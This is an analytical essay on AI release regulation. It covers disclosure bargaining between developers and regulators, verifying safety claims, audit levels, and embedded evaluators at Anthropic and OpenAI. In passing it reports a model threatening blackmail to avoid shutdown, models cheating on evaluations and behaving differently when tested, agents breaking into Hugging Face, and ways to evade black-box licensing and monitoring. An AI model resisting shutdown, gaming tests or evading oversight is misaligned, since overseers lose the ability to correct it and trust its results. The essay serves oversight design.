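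If there is no deadline and delay costs nothing, the two sides never agree without proof. The seller can always wait until someone finds proof. In the example, waiting is worth 0.5 on average, and a suspicious buyer never offers quite that much. If delay has any cost at all and the seller can make offers quickly enough, the two sides settle at once, even without a deadline. With a discount rate of 0.01 in the example, the price is about 0.46.

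### A developer and a regulator in the same game

In a negotiation over release, the developer is the seller and the regulator is the buyer. The item is an AI model that may be safe or dangerous, and the price is the terms of release, from 0 (restrictions so tight that the developer gains nothing) to 1 (no restrictions). The value v is what a safe model would earn the developer without an agreement, perhaps through internal deployment or sales in another country.

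The developer first proposes light restrictions, which only a regulator with encouraging test results of its own would accept. If the regulator refuses, the developer proposes tighter ones, and by the settlement date they agree on moderate restrictions, though neither has shown whether the model is safe.

Some of this applies well to AI release. The longer a developer goes without proving its model safe when it could have, the more suspicion it deserves. A deadline also affects the bargaining from the start, even if the two sides never reach it.

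Eső and Wallace's measure of a good outcome is the hardest part of their game to apply to AI release. If the seller sells a worthless item for 0.46, the buyer loses exactly what the seller gains. Only delay reduces total welfare in their game, so welfare rises when either side gets better at finding proof and they settle sooner. But when a developer releases a dangerous model, most of the damage falls on people who took no part in the negotiation.

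The ranking changes if we count dangerous releases instead of delay. Of 100 models in the original example, 50 are dangerous. The regulator finds proof against 7 of those before week 3, and the other 43 are released on the agreed terms. With the 30-week window, which scores better on Eső and Wallace's measure, 47 dangerous models are released. With the 21-week window, about 17 are, because the regulator has 21 weeks to find proof. A regulator that finds proof twice as fast would allow 46 dangerous releases, three more than the slower one, because it settles in the first week and barely uses its better tests.

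However, a developer that settles on the last day after a long silence often knows that its model is dangerous. By the same arithmetic, the developer is hiding proof of danger in about 7% of settlements reached in week 3 and 48% of those reached in week 21.

A regulator that accounted for harm to outsiders wouldn't settle on these terms. In the earlier $20 billion example, it should approve a full release only if the model is at least 95.2% likely to be safe. Suppose the regulator initially puts that probability at 97%, and the developer of a safe model would find proof of safety at the rate in the example. After about ten weeks without disclosure from the developer, the probability falls below 95.2%, and the regulator should refuse a full release even though it has seen no bad result.

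That calculation depends on developers being able to prove that a model is safe, which may be where the game fits AI least well. A single transcript can prove that a model will help with a dangerous task, but no comparable evidence can prove that it never will. If developers could find only proof of danger, those with safe models and those with something to hide would both stay silent forever, and the regulator would learn nothing by waiting. Eső and Wallace assume that developers can find conclusive evidence of either safety or danger, which keeps the mathematics manageable, and leave imperfect evidence to later research.

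The developer's motives fit better. A seller holding proof that the item is worthless is happy to settle at 0.46, and a developer may likewise profit from an unsafe release. But once the buyer proves that the item is worthless, the seller has nothing left to gain. A developer whose model is proved unsafe might still stand to earn $200 million, so it would dispute the test, offer a new safeguard or launch in another country. It can also repair the model, whereas the seller can't make a worthless item valuable. A developer that finds a danger in week 2 and quietly fixes it by week 6 has concealed something but has also made the release safer.

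Delay also costs the developer more than it costs the seller in Eső and Wallace's game. In the $20 billion example, the developer loses 1% of a safe model's value each day, and a much smaller loss would make the seller stop waiting. A developer with those costs would want to settle immediately, and the regulator could use that to get better terms.

A public regulator has little reason to hide good results from its own tests. It could publish all of them without delaying the settlement, because neither curve depends on hiding them. It would lose only the chance to impose restrictions that it knew a safe model didn't need.

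The largest difference from Eső and Wallace's game is that the regulator can have legal powers. It may be able to demand the developer's records, so that the developer can no longer choose what to disclose. It may also set the terms, whereas the seller makes every offer in the game. Making the offers gives the regulator more bargaining power, but it can also give the developer a new reason to withhold evidence.

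### When proof weakens the party that gives it

The unraveling argument assumes that someone with good news gains by proving it. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) studies cases where this fails because the other side can adjust its demands to what it learns. For example, if a shopper proves that she would pay $80 for a coat, the seller will charge her $80, so she gains nothing by proving it.

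Suppose a regulator can require spending on safeguards as a condition of release, and wants as much of it as possible. The release is worth between $0 and $400 million to the developer, with every amount equally likely, and the developer cancels if the regulator demands more than the release is worth. If the developer proves that the release is worth $300 million, the regulator can demand that full amount. The table shows three possible outcomes.

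| What developers prove about the value of release | Regulator's demand | Launches cancelled | Average spending on safeguards | Average gain to developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $200 million | Half | $100 million | $50 million |
| A range: $200–400 million, $100–200 million, $50–100 million and so on | The bottom of the range | None | $133 million | $67 million |
| The exact value | The exact value | None | $200 million | $0 |

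Both sides do better when the developer discloses a range for what it can afford than when it discloses nothing. For example, a developer that can afford only $120 million can show that it can't afford $200 million. The regulator then asks for $100 million instead of an amount the developer would have to refuse.

All three outcomes can persist. In the last row, for example, the regulator treats a silent developer as one that could afford $400 million, so the developer gains nothing by staying silent. Ali and colleagues prove a much more general version of this. Under their assumptions, voluntary disclosure can come arbitrarily close to any result that the two sides could reach if the informed side committed in advance to a rule for revealing information. The theory therefore allows almost anything from full disclosure to none, and the outcome depends on what each side expects of the other.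 In the pricing case, they narrow the range by assuming that people lean towards telling the whole truth when they lose nothing by it. This leaves only outcomes in which no mutually beneficial deal is missed, which rules out the first row.

They find the same pattern when no money changes hands. Suppose a developer has no duty to accept extra outside testing but would ideally like three weeks of it, and dislikes each week above three as much as each week below. It would agree to anything up to six weeks, since six is no worse for it than none. If it proves this, a regulator that wants as much testing as possible will propose six weeks, and the developer will gain nothing from its disclosure.

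Evidence that a model is safe doesn't usually have this drawback, because it gives the regulator less reason to demand anything. The drawback arises with evidence about what the developer could do or afford. An internal study showing that a stronger filter would cost $20 million and block most dangerous requests is useful safety evidence, but it also gives the regulator a reason to require the filter. Ali and colleagues trace the failure of unraveling to the receiver's freedom to choose any response. A regulator could give up some of that freedom by publishing in advance which conditions it would impose for which findings, and by ensuring that developers who disclose more keep part of the benefit.

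American insurance law has a stronger version of such a limit. Since 2008, it has barred health insurers from basing their contracts on genetic test results, partly because people might otherwise feel compelled to disclose their results. A similar ban would not suit safety evidence, because the regulator needs to act on what it learns.

Both sides can also hide possible compromises. *On the Strategic Disclosure of Feasible Options in Bargaining* (de Clippel and Eliaz, 2011) models two bargainers who each know one workable solution that the other doesn't. A developer might know that it could launch without the biology features, while the regulator might know of a government laboratory that could host a supervised trial. Both sides would prefer either solution to no deal. But each may withhold its own solution if the terms aren't very favourable to it, hoping that the other will propose one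 it likes better.

Suppose a solution splits a total gain of 1 between the two sides, and every split is equally likely. If both sides propose a solution, a coin toss picks one. Each side then hides any solution that would give it less than 0.24, and in about 5.6% of negotiations both stay silent and get nothing. If they instead use the Nash bargaining rule, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains and so favours even splits, the cutoff falls to 0.18 and the failure rate to 3.3%. De Clippel and Eliaz show that the Nash rule does best in this setting among the reasonable rules they consider, but that none of those rules eliminates the problem.

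In another version of the model, the bargainers can choose when to speak. Each immediately proposes a solution favourable to itself and delays a less favourable one. If all splits are equally likely, both sides do worse on average than when they must speak on a single occasion, under both the coin toss and the Nash rule. This supports fixing one date for the developer and the regulator to exchange proposals, rather than letting them make proposals throughout the review. The case is weaker if the developer may legally launch without a deal, because it then loses much less by staying silent.

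### Disclosure before a court case

Lawsuits are the closest well-studied parallel, because the two sides can settle or let a court establish the facts. *Sharing of Information Prior to Settlement or Litigation* (Shavell, 1989) considers plaintiffs who know how much they would win at trial and can prove it beforehand. All of them settle, but those with strong cases disclose their evidence and receive more than those with weak cases, who stay silent.

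Suppose awards range from $100,000 to $500,000, all equally likely, and a trial would cost each side $20,000. The defendant makes one settlement offer. A plaintiff who proves a $300,000 claim gets $280,000, which is what a trial would leave after costs. Plaintiffs with claims of up to $140,000 can stay silent and get $120,000. Some of them would take less, but an offer of $110,000 would send the silent plaintiffs with the largest claims to trial, and the extra legal costs would cancel out the saving. So a plaintiff with a $100,000 claim gets $40,000 more by staying silent than by proving the claim.

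Nobody goes to trial here, and Shavell finds that this holds generally as long as everyone can prove what they know. If some plaintiffs can't, those with weak claims stay silent too. The defendant can't tell them apart, so it offers less to everyone who is silent, and some plaintiffs with good claims go to trial.

A regulator should be cautious about universal settlement, because the weakest cases get the best deal relative to the facts and nobody examines them. In a dispute over money, overpaying a plaintiff by $40,000 may be cheaper than finding out the truth. But if the developers who withhold evidence are those with the most dangerous models, a settlement that leaves those models unexamined is the kind the regulator should want least.

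Courts can also order disclosure, which American lawyers call discovery. *An Analysis of Discovery Rules* (Sobel, 1989) models a plaintiff and a defendant who each have private information. The defendant makes an offer, which the plaintiff can accept or answer with a final demand. If disclosure costs anything, the defendant doesn't disclose voluntarily. A plaintiff who knows how strong the defence is can set the final demand at the most the defendant would pay to avoid a trial.

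In Sobel's game, compulsory disclosure leads to fewer trials, helps plaintiffs and hurts defendants. If regulators are in the plaintiff's position, developers have reason to oppose a disclosure duty even when it would make agreement easier. Sobel warns that these results depend heavily on how many offers the two sides can make and who has the last word. He also deliberately leaves out the effect on third parties, including what they might learn from the evidence, although they are the people the regulator is there to protect in a negotiation over an AI release.

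### Restraint in place of proof

A developer without proof may try to reassure the regulator by behaving cautiously, for instance by holding back a feature it could have sold. Starkov (2022), in *Only Time Will Tell*, asks how much anyone can learn from such conduct when the company can't commit to continuing it. He starts from Apple's argument that it had never raised its App Store commission and so lacked monopoly power.

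A single act of restraint is weak evidence that a developer is careful. If one cautious month were enough to convince the regulator, a careless developer would be cautious for a month, collect its reward and then become careless again. Restraint becomes informative only over time, as some careless developers give up pretending.

Suppose 80% of developers are careful, and each month a fifth of the careless ones still pretending to be careful reveal that they aren't. After one month of good behaviour, the probability that a developer is careful rises from 80% to 83%. After a year it is about 98%, and it never reaches 100%. Starkov shows that with more than two types of company, a regulator can identify only the worst type from conduct and can't tell the others apart. A review window of 30 or 60 days is therefore too short for good behaviour to replace evidence, though a developer's record over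 several releases could reasonably affect how closely the regulator looks.

### Bargaining in the laboratory

These theories assume that people draw the right conclusions from offers and silence, and use whatever bargaining advantage they have. Experiments cast doubt on both assumptions.

Pecorino and Van Boening (2015), in *Costly voluntary disclosure in a screening game*, had subjects bargain over a lawsuit. The plaintiff knew whether the case was strong or weak and could pay to prove it. The defendant, who didn't know, made the settlement offer. In theory no plaintiff should pay, because a defendant who learns that the case is strong will offer just enough to prevent a trial, and the plaintiff will have spent money for nothing. In the experiment, plaintiffs with strong cases disclosed 42% of the time.

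Disclosing earned plaintiffs a return of roughly zero, although theory predicted a loss. Pecorino and Van Boening think fairness explains much of the gap between theory and behaviour, since defendants don't take everything they could. This suggests that disclosure weakens a bargaining position less than Ali and colleagues' examples imply. But a return of zero still gives plaintiffs little reason to disclose, and they kept 58% of the strong cases hidden. A regulator that wanted developers to volunteer evidence would need to leave them visibly better off for doing so.

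The timing of disclosure also affects who discloses. In *Bargaining with Voluntary Disclosure and Endogenous Matching*, one player in each pair has private information and can truthfully reveal it. When the pairs already exist, low-type players, who have less to offer, disclose more to avoid a breakdown in bargaining. When players can disclose before they choose partners, high-type players also disclose, to attract a better partner. Both patterns appeared in the laboratory, as the theory predicted.

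A developer already in talks with its only regulator is like a player already paired with a bargaining partner, so the developer most likely to disclose evidence voluntarily is one that wants to show it can't meet heavy demands. To get developers with strong evidence to disclose it, a regulator might make them compete for something before talks begin, such as a limited number of early review slots.

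Evidence can also come from third parties while the two sides bargain, as when independent testers publish results one at a time. Ding and Lehrer (2025), in *Waiting for the Right Offer*, tested this with sellers who knew the quality of their goods and buyers who gradually received news about it. Without news, the average good was worth too little for buyers to offer a price that sellers of high-quality goods would accept.

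In the experiment, news made buyers less likely to lose money on low-quality goods, but it didn't increase total gains from trade. Buyers waited for more signals and raised their offers substantially only after enough good ones had accumulated. Sellers reacted less to the news and seemed to wait for a price they found acceptable. If regulators behave like these buyers, a steady flow of outside test results would slow agreement and prevent some bad approvals. A regulator worried about disasters should probably accept that tradeoff.

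People find it much harder to learn from how the other side bargains. *Unveiling the Failure of Positive Selection* (Chang, Kim and Lim, 2024) reports a two-round experiment in which a buyer could leave for an outside option. Buyers who value the good least have the most reason to leave, so a seller should conclude that those who stay value it highly. Only a few subjects reasoned as the theory requires.

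None of these experiments reproduces Eső and Wallace's game, where both sides can find proof and both can hide it. But the game demands reasoning that is at least as hard. The regulator has to lower its estimate a little with each week of silence, at a rate that depends on how easily the developer could have found proof. If the regulator did this too slowly, it would agree to looser terms than the evidence justified. The regulator can use the β(t) formula for the arithmetic, but someone still has to supply the rate, and the developer knows the most about it.

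## Checking whether the developer's claims are true

Any terms a regulator and a developer agree on depend on the developer's account of its own model. A filing may contain dozens of factual claims, such as a test score, the number of jailbreaks outsiders found, or a statement that no agent left its test environment. An independent verifier rarely has time to check them all, and the developer usually decides what the verifier may see.

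### Turning a claim into something that can fail

Suppose a filing states that a model "gives no meaningful help with biological weapons". No result could refute this, because the developer hasn't said how much help would be meaningful. The verifier could restate it as the claim that, on 200 named planning tasks, people using the helpful-only version succeed at most 5 percentage points more often than people using a search engine. A difference of 12 points would then refute the claim.

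A test's comparison group matters as much as the number it produces. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes a 2025 report in which Britain's AI Security Institute complained that many tests of whether models secretly work against their developers rely on anecdotes and "lack hypotheses and control conditions". In one well-known test, a model threatened to reveal an affair to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's researchers had set out to make the model resort to blackmail and kept closing off its other options until it did. The test showed that the model could blackmail someone, but not how often it would in ordinary use.

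The verifier also has to set the scoring rule before anyone sees the results, because the choice of rule can change the result. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated attempts in which the model cheated.

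In a simpler, invented case, a model makes 100 attempts at a dangerous task. It succeeds honestly in 40, cheats in 30 and fails in 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the verifier drops those attempts (40 ÷ 70), and 70% if cheating counts as success. If the safety limit is 50%, a developer that chose the rule after seeing the results could count cheating as failure and release the model. None of the three rules is obviously right, since a model that cheats by breaking into the scoring program hasn't done the task but has shown a different dangerous skill.

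The whole procedure has seven steps.

| Step | Access the verifier needs | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Restate each claim | The filing, and staff who can explain vague wording | The developer can't name a result that would refute the claim |
| Fix the scoring rule | The test tasks and the developer's own rule, with its date | Another reasonable rule turns a pass into a fail |
| Obtain access | A written agreement covering models, records and staff | The developer refuses or stalls without a good reason |
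| Rerun a sample of tests | The tested version, the tasks, the settings and enough computing power | The new score falls outside a margin fixed beforehand |
| Inspect raw records | Logs, transcripts, incident notes and private interviews | Runs are missing from the filing, or transcripts contradict their scores |
| Match the tested model to the released one | A fixed identifier for the model and its safeguards | The identifiers differ, or the two versions answer the same prompts differently |
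| Report what nobody checked | Freedom to publish without the developer's consent | Readers can't tell an unchecked claim from a confirmed one |

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditing standards already provide. A refusal is easier to interpret than a developer's silence in a voluntary report, because the verifier knows exactly what it asked for.

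### How many claims to check

Imagine a filing with 40 claims, of which 4 are false. If the verifier checks 10 at random, the chance that it misses all 4 false ones is

(30 × 29 × 28 × 27) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) = 30%,

so it finds at least one with a probability of 70%.

| Claims checked, out of 40 | Chance of finding a false claim if 4 are false | Chance if 1 is false |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43% | 13% |
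| 10 | 70% | 25% |
| 20 | 95% | 50% |
| 30 | 99.8% | 75% |

Random checks are good at catching a developer that is careless throughout, but they often miss a single important lie. If only one of the 40 claims is false, the verifier would need to check 38 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it. The verifier should therefore always check the few claims on which the release decision depends, plus a random sample of the rest.

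The table also assumes that a check always exposes a false claim. If it does so only 60% of the time, 10 checks have a 49% chance of finding at least one of the 4 false claims. A verifier with a fixed budget may then do better with fewer, more thorough checks.

The developer should file all its claims before it learns which ones the verifier will sample for checking. Otherwise it can be careful with only those.

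### Rerunning tests and reading the records

Rerunning an evaluation rarely produces the same score, so the verifier has to distinguish a false claim from chance variation. Suppose a developer reports that its model refuses 94% of harmful prompts, and the verifier tries 100 similar prompts and gets 90 refusals. A model that really refuses 94% would give 90 or fewer refusals about 8% of the time, so this result isn't enough to conclude that the claim is false. If the verifier tried 1,000 prompts and got 900 refusals, chance would be very unlikely to explain the difference.

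Even a successful rerun confirms only what happened in the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative beyond the test's specific settings. Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

Testers also need enough time, because they might otherwise report a serious flaw as harmless. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. The testers first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. After further analysis, they combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents to build an attack that worked about half the time.

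Records can reveal things that no rerun will reproduce, such as an incident during training, but their volume makes them hard to review. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they first got two days on site and eventually six. They had so much material that they had AI agents do much of the reading, though they described the agents' judgement as significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these AI agents' findings were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Verifiers who use AI to read the logs need to check a sample of its work as well as the developer's.

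The verifier also has to check whether the developer's evidence, even if accurate, supports its conclusion. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that the risks from automated AI research were limited, based partly on a survey of how people used its model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, for reasons that repeating it exactly wouldn't have revealed: its sample size, the wording and detail of its questions, and earlier METR research showing that people's answers to similar surveys are poorly calibrated.

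### Whether the tested model is the released one

A confirmed result is of limited use if the developer releases a different version of the model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine developers tell the public about the models they offer through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software use them.

| What the developer does | Developers, out of 9 |
|---|---|
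| Gives models dated or numbered versions | 9 |
| Publishes safety results with figures | 7 |
| Lists which version each general model name currently refers to | 2 |
| Names the exact tested version in its safety report | 1 |
| Lets outsiders confirm that the model on offer is the tested one | 0 |
| Allows outside benchmarking in its terms of service | 3 |

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers a version called "gpt-5-2025-08-07". OpenAI doesn't state in the card which dated version produced the results. DeepSeek kept one model name for 19 months while replacing the underlying model across ten documented releases.

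Anthropic states in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that the evaluations used the final released version, but some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest scores from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. This makes it harder to match a figure to the released product, though reporting the highest score is the cautious choice for a dangerous ability.

A model can also behave differently with the same weights. Microsoft's Azure service by default runs OpenAI models with a content filter that OpenAI's own API doesn't apply. A developer can change its filters, its standing instructions to the model or the system that decides which model answers a request without changing the model's name.

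A content hash, a short code calculated from a file, would solve part of this problem because in practice any change to the file changes the code. The hosting company Replicate already identifies each model version this way, which Abraham and Bucknall take as proof that it is feasible. But an outsider who can't see the files has to trust whoever calculates the hash, and a hash of the weights wouldn't reveal a weaker filter. A verifier with access to the developer's systems could calculate hashes for the model, filters and instructions during testing and again on launch day.

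Without that access, the verifier can compare the tested version's answers with the released version's. If the tested version refused 95% of a set of dangerous prompts and the released version refuses 85%, 200 prompts will usually be enough to show a difference. But if the change affects only one prompt in a thousand, 200 random prompts have only an 18% chance of including an affected one. Six of the nine developers have terms that ban benchmarking or could plausibly be used to stop it. Cohere explicitly prohibits it, although it has the highest percentage score on Abraham and Bucknall's wider measure of disclosure.

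These findings cover only public information, and developers may give a verifier more in private. One person scored all nine developers, although the co-author then audited the evidence.

Documents change between review and publication too. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 dated February 11, and then a revised version that it received on March 3. It listed the differences between its two reviews in an appendix, and said it would publish another if the public version contained changes that materially affected its opinion. A regulator could require every verifier to do the same with little extra work.

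### What different levels of access can reveal

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much an audit could have missed. Each level includes the access given at the levels below it. The researchers describe their cost estimates as loose and very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | Can find | Can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; several versions of a model, with filters on and off, and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in policy | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
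| 2 | Months; samples of logs, records of computing use, past incidents and staff interviews | Sloppy practice and selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Years; all models, relevant internal messages and continuous monitoring | Most concealment and large undisclosed training runs | Sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
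| 4 | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware inspections and unannounced visits | Deliberate deception, including small hidden runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026 the report described level 1 as the peak of existing practice. It recommended level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It said level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027 if serious investment began soon. Several of the report's many contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have some stake in the demand for audits.

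Delay is more likely than the fee to deter a big developer from buying a level 2 audit. If delay costs $10 million a day, as in the earlier $20 billion example, an audit that held up a launch for three months would cost about $900 million, hundreds of times the auditor's bill. The verifier therefore has to start long before the filing. Much of what it needs to know, such as how the company decides on releases and handles incidents, changes slowly enough to examine once or twice a year. The verifier would then only need to check what is new before each launch.

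Brundage and colleagues think another reason for the auditor to examine the whole company is that it can be unsafe even when one part is sound. A developer might protect its public API very well but its stored weights badly. A thief who copied the weights could then use the model without the safeguards the auditor had tested.

When a verifier gets access, the developer also worries about leaks, and the verifier worries that the developer will see the test questions and train its next model on them. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried software that runs a test inside a sealed part of a computer chip, so that neither side sees the other's secrets. So far they have used it only with small systems that aren't in commercial use.

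### When the verifier sees only the model's answers

A verifier with black-box access can send requests to a model and read its answers but can't inspect anything else. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) ask when a regulator with only this access can keep out every developer that breaks a rule without keeping out any that follow it.

In their scheme, a developer pays a fee to enter the market and receives a licence that limits its revenue according to its model's test results. Suppose the fee is $15 million and a model must refuse more than 90% of dangerous requests. The limit starts at $15 million, rises by 5% whenever the model refuses a test request and falls by 45% whenever it complies. If the model refuses exactly 90%, the rises and falls cancel out on average, so the developer can expect only to recover the fee. After 50 requests, the expected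 limit is about $107 million for a model that refuses 98% and about $1 million for one that refuses 80%. A developer that knows its model refuses less than 90% can therefore expect to lose money by entering, and stays out.

Singh and colleagues tried a similar licence on two image classifiers. The first relied partly on the water in the background to recognise waterbirds, which the rule discouraged, and it never recovered its fee of 15. The second was trained to rely less on the background, and its licence grew to the maximum of 250.

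The scheme can fail when a rule has several parts. Suppose a model must answer fewer than 12% of dangerous biology requests and fewer than 12% of dangerous cyber requests. Model A answers 20% of the biology requests and no cyber requests, and Model B does the reverse, so both break the rule. A developer that sends each request to A or B at random will answer 10% of each kind and pass without improving either model.

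Singh and colleagues prove that a perfect scheme exists only if mixing non-compliant models always produces another non-compliant model (mathematically, the set of non-compliant evidence distributions must be closed and convex). This is because, under any licence based on a single piece of evidence, the mixture's expected revenue is the average of A's and B's. If neither A nor B can recover the fee, the mixture can't either, and neither can an honest developer whose single model answers 10% of each kind of request. With many test results, a regulator could distinguish the honest model from A or B alone, but still not from the mixture.

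The regulator could limit the average of the two rates instead. If it set that limit at 8%, A, B and their mixture would all fail, because each averages 10%. But a model that answered 15% of biology requests and no cyber requests would pass with an average of 7.5%, although the original rule would exclude it. A verifier that can inspect the developer's systems has a simpler remedy, because it can see that two models are taking turns.

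### Who pays the verifier

The best-known field evidence on auditors' pay comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and a colleague report a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers changed the system:

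- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent technicians to repeat some of the measurements.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants they audited also polluted about 0.21 standard deviations less, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

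The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell from it which change mattered most. Checking an AI audit is also harder than checking a chimney reading, which a technician can repeat with the same instrument and compare with an agreed limit. But the conflict of interest is the same, and an AI auditor with only a few possible clients has even more reason to please them.

Auditors may still do superficial audits even if a regulator pays them for each unsafe developer they catch, according to a model in *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024). Suppose a thorough audit costs the auditor $1 million more than a superficial one and catches an unsafe developer 60% of the time, while a superficial audit never does. With a $3 million bounty, a thorough audit of an unsafe developer earns the auditor an expected $0.8 million more than a superficial one (60% × $3 million − $1 million). But developers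 can see how good their auditor is, and they behave safely when it is thorough. The auditor then earns no bounty to cover the extra $1 million and goes back to superficial audits, after which developers stop being careful.

Bova and his co-authors recommend paying every auditor and taking the money back if the government later finds that the auditor missed something. With a payment of $1.2 million, a thorough auditor whose client behaves safely keeps $0.2 million after its extra costs. A superficial auditor whose client cuts corners has to return the full payment. In simulations where 50 auditors and 50 AI companies copied their more successful peers, the bounty had almost no effect. The refundable payment led many auditors to become thorough when the risks were high enough to justify it, though some still lapsed.

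The benefit was weaker with only 10 AI companies, which is closer to the number at the frontier. The payment can also make companies more cautious than society would want when risks are low. And the government has to find out about missed failures, which is difficult if they happen inside a company. Repeat checks like those in Gujarat would help, because a second verifier could find the first one's mistakes before they led to an accident.

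Brundage and colleagues would allow developers to pay for audits at the two lower levels, with safeguards such as waiting periods before auditors can take jobs at the companies they audit. From level 3 upwards, the money would have to come from a source other than the developer. They also suggest a body to audit the auditors, like the one that supervises American accounting firms, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

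### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match this. On September 29, the heads of six big American technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

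The first dispute was over publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict editorial control on October 5. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. Part of the difficulty is real, since readers can need details that a developer considers trade secrets in order to judge the risk.

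Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced on October 15, is much closer to the original pledge than anything OpenAI has signed. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks those redactions were justified. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. But those examiners work for the regulator, and a bank can't end the arrangement.

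OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16. The table compares them with two of Anthropic's.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
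| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff it can talk to |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and reward | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results on models that stay inside the company |
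| Goodfire, at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Mainly informs OpenAI's own researchers |

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the access falls well short of an employee's. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies, which he considers the main purpose of an embedded evaluator. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase. It and Transluce intend to follow up in early 2027 with about eight weeks of work, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

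The interview terms could matter most for incidents that only a few employees know about. Apollo can't publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. A regulator could learn a good deal from such refusals if it treats them with suspicion.

Staff also have to be willing to talk to evaluators. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. The public evidence doesn't establish why OpenAI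 dismissed them, but employees who believe Balesni have good reason to tell evaluators less.

Evaluators' financial ties to developers also remain a problem. Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. This would remove the fee, but the nonprofits would still need Anthropic's goodwill to keep their access. In all these arrangements the developer still chooses its evaluator, just as the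 plants in Gujarat chose their auditors before the experiment.

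## Deciding on release and penalising concealment

Once the regulator has the filing and the verifier's report, it must decide whether to permit a full release, permit one with conditions or for a limited group of users, order more tests, or refuse. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the regulator can also order the developer to withdraw it later.

### Setting the threshold

The regulator can err by releasing a dangerous model or by refusing a safe one. Let H be the harm a dangerous model would do, B the benefit of a safe one, and p the probability that the model is safe. Release is better than refusal when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, which means

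p > H ÷ (H + B).

With the earlier figures of $20 billion and $1 billion, the threshold is 95.2%. It would be 66.7% if the harm were $2 billion and 99.5% if it were $200 billion. A regulator that thought those last two amounts equally likely should use their average, $101 billion, which gives 99%, close to the threshold for the larger harm alone.

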